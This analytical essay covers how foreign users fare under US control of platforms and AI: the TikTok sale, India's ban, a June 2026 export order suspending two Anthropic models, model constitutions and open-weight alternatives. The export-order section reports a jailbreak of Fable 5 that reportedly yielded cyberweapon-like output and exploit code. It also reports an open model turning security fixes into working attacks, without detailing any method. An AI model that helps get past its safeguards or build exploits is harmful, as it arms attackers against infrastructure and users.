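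Two investors in TikTok's competitors have asked a federal appeals court to declare that the extensions were unlawful and that the deal breaches the Act. They also say the deal rewarded the President's allies, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026). Trump has called Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, a friend, and MGX bought $2 billion of a cryptocurrency from a company linked to the Trump family. Foretek's *Engineers Ask To Add Whistleblower To TikTok Sale Case* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the investors sought to add a former ByteDance employee's allegations to the case.

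The government wants the case dismissed, arguing that the investors sued too late and lack standing (MLex, *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal*, 2026). The Act allows 90 days to challenge a presidential determination. Trump said in 2025 that the deal qualified, but it closed in January 2026 and the investors sued in March. The result may therefore depend on whether the 90 days began when Trump said the deal qualified or when it closed. As of the latest reported step, in June, the Justice Department was still seeking dismissal.

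Fortune (2026) points out that the venture resembles Project Texas, ByteDance's earlier offer to store American data locally under an independent board and let officials inspect its code. The US government had found that offer inadequate. The main difference is that ByteDance now owns less than a fifth of the venture, which matters much less if the danger came from the algorithm rather than from ownership.

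### The reciprocity argument

Other countries can turn the American case against TikTok into a case against American platforms:

1. The United States was entitled to judge that a foreign adversary must not control a platform its people used, and to force a sale.
2. Like cases should be treated alike.
3. American control of Facebook or YouTube puts people in other countries in a like position.
4. Other countries may therefore make the same judgement about US platforms.

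Someone who thinks the Act was a mistake can reject the first premise. The Supreme Court found the Act constitutional, but that does not make it wise or fair, and Justice Gorsuch expressly left its wisdom aside. The argument is therefore strongest against people who defend the Act, including the large majorities in Congress that voted for it. They also have to explain why the ban could wait another year if the danger was serious enough to justify it.

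American broadcasting law gives the argument firmer support. The House report says that the United States has restricted foreign ownership of media outlets and broadcast licences for more than 100 years. Those limits have never applied only to adversaries. Rupert Murdoch, an Australian, became an American citizen in 1985 so that he could buy US television stations. The scarcity of airwaves, which defenders of the rules can cite, explains why the government hands out licences but not why an Australian would make a worse owner than an American.

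Few people would deny the second premise, though one could argue that states have no duty to be consistent with one another. In that case, the United States could not accuse Brazil or the EU of unfairness either, and would have to rely on its tariffs.

### Whether China's power over its companies is different

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. The obvious reply is that China is a rival of the United States and can compel its companies to serve the state, whereas America's allies have little to fear from Washington.

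American law also lets the government use companies to spy on foreigners. Biden signed a renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act on 20 April 2024, four days before he signed the TikTok Act. Under Section 702, the government could make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending Europeans' data to the United States, partly because of this power. A replacement with more safeguards survived a challenge in the EU's General Court in 2025.

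The US and Chinese legal systems still differ a good deal. When Chinese-owned TikTok challenged Trump's attempt to ban it in 2020, American judges blocked his orders because he had exceeded his powers. An American company could hardly expect to win such a case against China's leadership in a Chinese court. US companies can also challenge government demands for data and publish how many they receive. These are checks on the government, but a user in Nairobi has to hope that the company will use them for her. The US government can also order American companies to exclude foreigners, as it did with two AI models in June 2026.

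Rivalry matters because it makes abuse more likely. China has more reason to blackmail an American official than the United States has to blackmail a Danish one. But the law's list of foreign adversaries reflects whom Congress distrusts, and every other country has its own view of whom to distrust. Relations between allies can also deteriorate faster than a country can replace the platforms it depends on.

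How much rivalry should count depends partly on the dispute between Pettit and Lazar. If the problem is domination, Denmark has a complaint about unchecked American power even while the two countries are friends. If the problem is the risk of wrongful interference, friendship and independent courts weaken that complaint. The Supreme Court came closer to the second view, since it considered what China might reasonably be expected to do, but it accepted a prediction without proof of past misuse. An ally that applied the same standard would not need to show that Washington had already spied on its people through Facebook.

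### India's ban in 2020

India acted against TikTok four years before Congress did. In June 2020, Chinese and Indian troops fought on their disputed border in the Himalayas, and 20 Indian soldiers died. Two weeks later India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, which had about 200 million users there. It cited national security and the transfer of users' data abroad. The US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, welcomed the ban.

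India's case closely resembles the American one, and its rivalry with China was more violent, so anyone who accepts the TikTok Act should accept that India could object to Chinese control too. This does not justify everything India did. Ministers used the existing blocking power in Section 69A, so no legislature voted on the ban, and the companies could answer the accusations only after losing their users. India also gave ByteDance no option to sell.

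India's ban on TikTok did not give Indians a platform under Indian control, either. Instagram launched Reels, its short-video feature, in India nine days later, and YouTube began testing Shorts there in September. Many people who had posted on TikTok moved to these and other American services. If foreign control itself was the problem, India had mostly replaced Chinese control with American control, although it had more reason to trust the United States.

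### An ally that demands a sale

If an allied democracy of 40 million people ordered Meta to sell Instagram's business there, it would have a legitimate interest in protecting its residents' data, much as Congress had with TikTok. Instagram holds its users' private messages and contacts, and American law can require Meta to hand them over.

The ally would find it harder to justify forcing Meta to sell. American officials negotiated with ByteDance for about two years before Congress acted, and said the company had refused to stop sending American users' data to China. The ally would first have to find out whether Meta would store data locally, admit inspectors or make binding promises like those it gave the European Commission. If Meta agreed and kept its word, the remaining danger might be too small to justify a forced sale.

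US sanctions on officials from allied countries could strengthen the ally's case. The United States has already sanctioned Judges Prost and Hohler, who are citizens of two allies, Canada and Slovenia. An ally whose judges or ministers were sanctioned in the same way would have evidence that the United States uses its companies against allies too. A locally owned Instagram might keep serving the sanctioned officials, but not if it depended on software licensed from Meta, because the sanctions could apply to the licence.

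The ally would also struggle to enforce a sale. MeriTalk's *TikTok’s Ownership Changed, Lawmakers Want to Know What Didn’t* reports that Trump thanked President Xi Jinping for approving the TikTok deal, so even the United States sought the home state's agreement. Washington could refuse to let Meta export its algorithm, or impose tariffs as it did on Brazil. Meta might also abandon a market of 40 million people rather than create a local competitor.

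If the sale did go ahead, users would have to worry about who bought Instagram. An elected prime minister could steer it to a friend, much as the investors suing in Washington say Trump did with TikTok. The government would have less reason to police the platform, and posts by the government's critics might be harder to find than when Meta owned it.

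## Who sets the terms for foreign users of US AI

The TikTok Act let the US government decide who could own a foreign service that Americans used. In June 2026, the government used a different law to decide who could use the newest AI models from Anthropic, an American company. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after their release.

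Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same system. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block requests to do things like find security flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, to defend their own systems.

### Whom the order covered

The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

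The term "foreign person" in export law differs slightly from "foreign user" as used so far, because it includes people who live in the United States without being citizens or permanent residents, except refugees and a few others. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, confirms in its guidance *Deemed exports* that permanent residents are exempt from the rules on disclosures within the country. A Kenyan student in Boston on a student visa therefore lost her right to use Fable 5, while her Kenyan neighbour with a green card did not. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States.

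The term also includes foreign governments, and the order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). After 12 June the institute needed an American licence to use the model.

### How using a model could count as an export

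Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period required for an ordinary rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Commerce does not publish these letters, so foreign users learned of the order only because Anthropic announced it.

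An export control is a legal limit on sending or disclosing goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" to include both sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind is called a deemed export. If an Indian engineer working in San Francisco on a visa opens a controlled design file, the law treats the file as exported to India.

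It is much less clear that using a chatbot fits either definition. Suppose a programmer in Nairobi pastes some code into Claude and asks it to find a mistake. Her text travels to a data centre, where the model generates a reply that is sent back to her. She never receives the model's weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy.

| What the foreign person gets | Is it an export? | Who would lose it |
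|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes, if the government controls the model | Anthropic's own foreign engineers |
| An answer containing controlled technical information | Arguable | People who ask about certain subjects |
| The ability to send questions and get answers | Doubtful | Every foreign user |

The order was issued on the assumption that the last row describes an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch, because Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules and said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay answers that people can also reconstruct source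 code from object code, the form that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. This comparison is less useful for the programmer in Nairobi than for the student in Boston, because the exclusion applies only to disclosures inside the United States.

The middle row shows another legal argument the government could make. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include an answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon. If so, Commerce could restrict dangerous answers. But to justify cutting off every foreigner, including those with harmless requests, it would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous requests from the rest. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export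 controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled technology, evidently because it doubted that existing law covered remote use.

Commerce also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. Anthropic already refused to serve users in those two countries. Some people there surely evaded Anthropic's ban, but most people who lost access because of the order lived in countries that the regulation does not mention.

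### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic switched both models off for everybody within hours. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address suggests where a user is and a bank card suggests where she banks, but neither reveals her citizenship. Business customers posed a harder problem, because their software sends requests automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing for such customers, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that a company might breach the order if its internal tools passed on a foreign employee's request.

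Shutting the models off for Americans also put pressure on the government, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that this may have been part of the purpose. The company had a good legal reason for the shutdown as well, so both explanations could be true.

The shutdown probably also helped foreigners, because it gave Americans the same grievance. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion employs developers in Canada and argues that no existing category of export control covers access to a model in the cloud. The programmer in Nairobi would have had a much weaker case. She has no First Amendment rights in an American court, and the export-control statute exempts Commerce's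 decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left the court with little to decide.

If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, Americans could have kept Fable 5 and only foreigners would have lost it. Few American companies would then have had a reason to sue. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and review what those users can access. These checks would let a company obey the next order without cutting off its American customers, which would make the order easier for the US government to keep in force.

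### What the government and the company said

The government never published a full account of its reasons. Rozenshtein summarises an explanation from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards, and that the result amounted to a working cyberweapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

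The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Anthropic later confirmed that the government had acted on a report by Amazon's researchers. Early reports, including *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026), had instead linked the order to a jailbreak posted on X on 10 June.

Anthropic called the problem minor. It first said that the technique had found a few simple, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. On 30 June the company said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail it had left out of its first statement. But it said that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, made by a Chinese company.

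Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and ran these tests itself, so its account needs independent checking. But if the result about Kimi is right, the order did little for security, because a hostile government could have used the Chinese model to find those flaws, while a hospital in Toronto lost a tool for finding them first.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless makes a better argument for the government. She describes a fast and sweeping suspension as the conservative choice when officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, because they can stop the export first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. This would justify a few days of caution, but it doesn't explain why nationality was the right test. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and the order as worded would not have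 prevented it.

Export control sorts people by nationality because Congress designed it to keep technology from foreign countries. Anthropic says it would accept a law that let the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. Such a law could apply regardless of nationality, withdrawing dangerous models and leaving safe ones available.

The order may also have had a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cybersecurity abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. This doesn't establish that the order was a punishment, but if it was, foreign users were affected by a dispute between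 an American company and its own government.

### Who got the models back first

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The letter also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. A software engineer in Bangalore could therefore regain access if she worked for an approved American company, while an Indian company with the same skills and need had to wait.

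Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for forbidden requests, and said it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Nobody represented the programmer in Nairobi in the negotiations, and the model she got back was slightly more restrictive because the classifier also blocks more of the harmless requests made during ordinary coding.

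Anthropic also committed to give the US government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common standard for the industry. It presented these commitments partly as a continuation of existing work and did not call them conditions for lifting the order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what the company had changed to satisfy Commerce, especially on foreigners' access. Lutnick said the two sides had worked together "to ensure alignment across the US Government and strengthen America's leadership in AI".

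Anthropic hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination. For now, the US government gets the early access and the warnings, and another government would have to negotiate its own arrangement.

### The view from South Africa

Dewald van Staden, technical co-founder of the South African start-up Siglia, had 275 software agents building products for his clients. On the Friday of the order, he was adding new ones that ran on Fable 5. He told TechCentral that when he looked again on Sunday, his entire staff of agents had stopped working.

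Van Staden called the order a complete embargo on the best AI and compared it to rich countries' hoarding of vaccines during the pandemic. The comparison overstates what happened. Anthropic's older models and its rivals' products stayed available, most of his agents could presumably have run on one of those, and Americans lost Fable 5 too. But Commerce gave him and Anthropic's other customers no time to prepare, whereas companies got about a month to wind down their dealings with Judge Akane after the Treasury put her on its sanctions list.

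A customer in Johannesburg also had no practical way to apply for an exception himself, because the letter required Anthropic to apply for the licences. He would have needed the company to take up his case with the Commerce Department.

TechCentral's opinion piece concludes that South Africa should invest in open-source models that no foreign government can switch off, a proposal the next section examines. R Street Institute, an American think tank, objects to the policy on different grounds. It argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of chips that inspectors can count. Fable 5 is a poor example for that argument because Anthropic kept the model on servers it controlled and could cut off users worldwide in an evening, which no customs service could do with chips already sold.

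### Approved customers for GPT-5.6

In late June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The government asked it to hold back, and the company gave a preview only to partners the government had approved. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI planned a wider release in the following weeks.

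The delay was short, but this arrangement gave foreigners even less basis for a challenge than the order against Anthropic did. Anthropic had received a letter that cited laws, so Legion's lawyers could argue that those laws did not apply, whereas OpenAI complied with a request. Wingrove and Metz give no criteria for the approvals, so a company in Lagos left off the list could not have known whether it was excluded because of its nationality, its business or OpenAI's own preference.

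The government's request to OpenAI resembles the pressure on Facebook over COVID-19 posts, except that OpenAI said publicly that it was acting on the request. That would make the link between the government's request and the company's action easier to prove than it was in *Murthy v. Missouri*. A foreign company would still have to identify an American law that officials broke by making the request.

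Washington has since returned to controlling chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rented restricted chips through data centres in other countries. Members of Congress were also trying to add a permanent ban on China's remote access to the most advanced chips to the annual defence bill. Although renting a chip is different from asking a chatbot a question, both measures treat remote use as something the government should control, so the theory behind the June order looks less like a one-off. The roundup also describes a business group's plan to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, a power that would not need to depend on the user's nationality.

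### Who writes the rules for a model's behaviour

Foreign users who keep their access still depend on the company to decide what the model will do for them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values and priorities it wants the model to have and which it uses in training. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, was the main author, with help from a few colleagues. Anthropic said it had asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, sets out how ChatGPT should behave.

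Both documents rank the company's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on the model, then instructions from users. If a bank in Nairobi puts Claude in its app and tells it to discuss only banking, Claude should refuse to answer a customer's question about her rights as a tenant.

The constitution also gives her some protections that the bank cannot remove. Claude should tell her when it cannot help, so that she can look elsewhere, and direct her to emergency services if someone's life is in danger. It should not deny being an AI when she sincerely asks. These protections do not depend on nationality, so on paper she has the same ones as a customer in Ohio.

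She has no good way to enforce them. If Claude pretended to be human, she could report the conversation to the bank or to Anthropic, but neither would have to give her a ruling. Both AI companies let people appeal account suspensions but decide the appeals themselves. European law may not help much either. The Digital Services Act's rights to an internal appeal and an independent dispute body apply only to platforms, and the Commission has classed ChatGPT as a search engine. A user in Lyon can therefore use those rights when Facebook deletes her post but not when ChatGPT refuses her question.

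Critics object to Anthropic calling its document for Claude a "constitution". In politics, a constitution usually limits the people in power and gives others rights against them, and citizens can often change it. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution, interprets it and can replace it whenever it likes. The company concedes in the document that the legal meaning can mislead, and says it uses the word to mean something closer to what constitutes Claude's character.

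The criticism is right about users' rights, though it leaves out a limit that the document is meant to place on Anthropic, its author. The document tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But Anthropic also trains Claude, so it could remove this limit by training the next version without it. Users are therefore still dominated, in Pettit's sense, however good the document is.

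### Asking the public what a model should do

Both companies have asked members of the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of the public constitution's content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The model trained on the public version showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

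Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3. All the participants were American, so people in India or Brazil who used Claude 3 got a rule that Americans had chosen.

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in about twenty countries to rank answers to questions on which values differ, then compared their choices with its Model Spec. The company found that people largely agreed with the document. It revised some passages where they did not, but OpenAI itself decided which disagreements to act on.

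A sample that size averages about fifty people per country, too few to show what Kenyans think even if some participants were Kenyan. It could still reveal a rule that people dislike almost everywhere. In Schmidt's terms, these exercises provide a little input legitimacy, because foreigners can make suggestions but can't insist on them. Facebook at least promised to follow the results of its 2009 and 2012 votes if enough people took part.

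There is some evidence that omitting other countries matters. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic compared an AI model's answers to international survey questions with those of people in different countries. The model's answers were closest to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to the views of that language's speakers. Models have changed a lot since then, so the result may not hold for Claude or ChatGPT now. A company could repeat the test on each new model and publish the results by country at little expense.

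### An oversight board for AI

Members of Meta's Oversight Board argue that AI companies need an independent body like theirs. They think a few companies should not be the only judges of choices that affect people's rights worldwide, and that some governments would use that power to silence critics.

Such a body would have to work differently from Meta's Oversight Board. A Facebook post stays the same while the Board considers it, and if Meta restores the post, everyone can see it again. A chatbot writes each answer for one person and may answer the same question differently an hour later, so a ruling on a single refusal would achieve very little. A body overseeing AI could do more by testing the model on many versions of a question. It might find that a chatbot explains an Iranian protest slogan in English but refuses to in Persian, and then require the company to correct the difference.

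An oversight board for an AI company would need access to the model, funding the company could not withdraw, and the power to bind the company on general rules. Meta has never given its own Oversight Board that last power. The board should also take complaints from people who do not use the service, since a chatbot can spread false accusations about them too.

Even a board with all those powers could not have kept Fable 5 running in South Africa. The board could bind Anthropic, but the Commerce Department issued the order, and Anthropic would have faced prosecution for obeying the board instead. At most, the board could have required the company to publish any government request that limited foreigners' access. That requirement would have been more useful for GPT-5.6.

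### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a committee of each company's board responsible for the subject (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

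These promises could benefit people abroad. If an auditor discovered that a model helped users attack power stations and the company fixed the problem, the fix would protect Kenyans as well as Americans. But the Accord is voluntary, and neither Americans nor foreigners can enforce it in court. Americans can vote against a president who lets the companies break their word, and their representatives in Congress can summon the executives to explain themselves. A foreign government that wanted to rely on the Accord would have to ask Washington to take up the matter, three months after Washington had ordered Anthropic to cut off that government and all its citizens.

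## Where the comparison between platforms and AI holds and fails

The June 2026 order kept foreigners off Fable 5 for 19 days. That is far too short to show how they would fare if one country controlled the leading AI systems for decades. US platforms have had foreign users for about twenty years, so their history might be a better guide, if AI resembles a platform closely enough.

### The argument from precedent

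The argument for expecting the same again has four premises:

1. US platforms governed foreigners who had no vote in the United States.
2. The platforms' rules followed American law, American politics and the companies' revenue.
3. Voluntary oversight left the final decision with the company, and outside control worked mainly for states with large markets.
4. A country that dominated AI would stand in a similar relation to foreigners.

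If these claims are true, foreigners should expect similar treatment if one country dominates AI. They would live under rules they had no part in making, and an election abroad could change those rules. They could count on a remedy only if the company needed their country's market.

The argument is an analogy, so even if its premises are true, its conclusion is likely rather than certain. Almost all the evidence comes from one country, the United States. China might treat foreign users of its AI better or worse than the United States has treated foreign users of Facebook.

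### The best objection to each premise

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that users experience platforms' content rules and ranking as something like law, and judge them by the standards they apply to public authorities. This is his reply to the usual objection that platforms did not govern anyone because they only set terms for a service people could refuse. He extends the argument to the constitutions that AI companies write for their models. In his view, a body like Meta's Oversight Board can make a company's decisions fairer without justifying the company's power to make them. Abiri is describing what people believe, though, and they could be mistaken.

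One objection to the second premise is that American influence often helped foreigners. Dissidents posted things on Facebook that their own governments would have punished, partly because American law left the company free to host them. Meta also follows other countries' laws when it hides posts. The objection narrows what follows from the premise but doesn't refute it, because whether platforms treated foreigners well or badly depended heavily on decisions made in the United States.

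People without a large market behind them have sometimes won, as Iranian programmers did with GitHub. This counts against the third premise, although they needed the company to take up their case. A better objection is that outside control is new. The European Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act only in December 2025, so the next twenty years may go differently.

The fourth premise is the most disputed, because one country may never dominate AI. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes AI development as concentrated in a handful of companies in the United States, China and Europe, and the rules as coming from many overlapping bodies with no central institution. It cites a count of 166 AI governance initiatives launched by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 by national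 authorities. But many of these were recommendations, and none could have kept Fable 5 running in Johannesburg.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that leading in invention matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread a new technology most widely through their economies. If he is right, a country could prosper without building the best models, though it would still need a supplier of good ones.

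The country that leads in AI might also depend on others for its tools. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands leverage over American AI that it never had over Facebook. So far the Dutch government has used its control over these machines mainly against China, at the US government's urging.

Tallberg and colleagues report that some scholars instead liken AI to the steam engine or electricity, and that others draw lessons for military AI from nuclear weapons. If AI is like electricity, it matters little in the long run who had it first, because other countries will learn to build their own. If it is like nuclear weapons, a few states will keep it and the rest will rely on treaties and inspections. The platform comparison fits best where a company writes rules for what its chatbot tells millions of people, and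 much less well where a government treats a model as a weapon.

### Companies and governments

Platform companies made most of the rules on their platforms, and the government stepped in occasionally. Meta had a reason to keep foreign users because it could sell advertising to them. The Commerce Department has no such reason, and it lost no revenue when Anthropic lost paying customers because of its restriction on Fable 5.

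Companies' desire for money has protected foreign users to some extent, but foreigners lose that protection when a government decides who may use a model. US sanctions are a closer precedent for questions of access than Meta's content rules, and they suggest that foreigners would fare worse.

In some ways, a government is easier to negotiate with than a company. Kenya has an embassy in Washington and can sign a treaty with the United States, whereas Meta can change its terms of service at any time. Close allies benefit most from this advantage, but it didn't help them much in June, when Britain's AI Security Institute lost the right to use the model it had helped to test.

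### Work, defence and public services

A deleted post might cost the Kenyan shopkeeper a day's sales. If her bank, her clinic and the tax office all ran on one foreign model, losing it could do her far more harm, and her country's army might depend on it too. By Lazar's standards, the people in charge must justify themselves more fully when the stakes are higher. A threat to withdraw the service also becomes more frightening. In Myanmar, though, platforms' moderation of posts could also be a matter of life and death, so the contrast with AI is less sharp than these examples suggest.

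Tallberg and colleagues describe a scandal in the Netherlands, where a faulty algorithm led the authorities to wrongly demand that parents repay child benefits, pushing tens of thousands of families into poverty. The government eventually resigned. If the fault had been in a model rented from an American company, Dutch voters could still have punished the ministers who chose it, but not its developers.

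Hospitals and ministries have more bargaining power than someone who clicks "agree". They can insist on a notice period and pay for a backup. Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, told Dawn that big companies used to pick either Anthropic or OpenAI, but that now "no one buys only one". Buying from both would protect a hospital if one company failed, but not from an order that covered every American company.

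### Answers that nobody else sees

When Facebook deletes a post, its author knows, and her friends may notice. A chatbot gives its answer to one person, who usually cannot tell whether someone in another country would have got a better one. According to Abiri, outsiders struggle to understand such systems both because the statistics are too complex for most people to follow and because companies keep the details secret. If an AI company softened its model's answers about an American president, foreign users might never find out.

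In one respect, however, AI is easier to check than a platform. A researcher in Nairobi cannot see other people's Facebook feeds without Meta's help, but she can put the same questions to a chatbot as often as she can afford. She might ask 1,000 harmless questions in English and the same 1,000 in Swahili, and find that the model refuses 4% of the English questions and 8% of the Swahili ones. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. The test might cost a few dollars, and it would give her good evidence of unequal treatment.

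Her test would still miss a lot. The company can change the model the next day, and a bank's app may add instructions that she cannot see. She would also have to guess which questions to ask. Private answers make it harder for ordinary users to notice bad treatment, but easier for a determined outsider to prove it.

### Leaving for an open or Chinese model

People can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them without the developer's continuing permission. If such models are good enough, foreign users have a way to leave that Facebook's users never had. A chatbot also works just as well when none of the user's friends have it, so a shopkeeper can switch without waiting for her customers to switch too.

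Researchers usually express the quality of open-weight models as a lag, meaning the time since a closed model first reached the same score.

| Test | Lag of the best open-weight models | Published |
|---|---|---|
| General capability index | 4 months on average | May 2026 |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity tasks | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

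These figures come from *Open-weight models*, an overview page by the research organisation Epoch AI. The gap on the general index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months, so open models do not seem to have gained ground since.

A short lag can coexist with a large gap in ability. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found in June that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, scored 51 on another index and matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But Claude Fable 5 scored 60. (It was switched off for everyone on the day of that comparison, so the gap to the best model people could use was probably smaller.)

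A model half a year behind the newest is a tolerable substitute for a programmer who wants help with ordinary code, but less so for someone defending a power station against attackers who have the newest one. Even models that are behind are powerful enough to be dangerous. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

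Many developers have already moved away from American models, at least on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Dawn reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of its traffic fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026. Cheng (2026), in *China's cheap AI flood*, wrote in July that Chinese models processed more than four times as much text there as American ones. That would leave American models with less than a fifth of the traffic, so the two sources must be using different weeks or different measures.

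The June order cannot explain most of this shift. Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter by February, and Cheng attributes their rise to price.

OpenRouter is also a poor sample of the world's AI use. Its customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, and it doesn't count people who open ChatGPT or companies that buy directly from Anthropic. Van Staden, the South African developer, gave TechCentral an estimate that American labs handle 90% of AI web traffic but only 35% of the requests that software sends. The South China Morning Post, owned by the Chinese AI developer Alibaba, reported that Chinese open models accounted for nearly 30% of "total global use" in 2025, but that figure came from a report by OpenRouter and an investment firm. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, writes that open models still account for only a fraction of all use. Airbnb, which has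 adopted Chinese models, calls its use of them "limited".

A foreign user who leaves an American AI provider by downloading a model still needs chips to run it. Large models need expensive ones, and TechCentral points out that American labs are buying much of the supply. A Kenyan company could rent chips from Amazon or Microsoft, but it would still be exposed to US government orders. Smaller models partly solve this problem. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year of their release.

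Indians who lost TikTok moved mostly to American services, and someone who leaves Claude for a Chinese model may also exchange one foreign supplier for another. This exchange is better than the Indians' was, because a company cannot take back model weights that people have already downloaded. But it can stop releasing the weights of new models. Alibaba already offers some Qwen models only through its own servers, according to Epoch AI's table. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models like Mythos are dangerous, "China will also not want them to be open".

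For now, AI users, especially developers, are better off than the platform record suggests because they can switch to other models. That advantage will last only if a few Chinese companies keep releasing their best models for free and the Chinese government keeps allowing it.

### When a country cannot do without the service

Brazil could block X for 39 days because Brazilians could manage without it. Blocking a model that runs hospitals would be another matter.

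Suppose a country pays an AI company $200 million a year, and a month without the company's model would cost the country $1 billion in lost work. Blocking the model for a month would cost the company about $17 million and the country sixty times as much. The company would therefore be unlikely to believe a government threat to block the model, but the government would have good reason to worry if the company threatened to leave.

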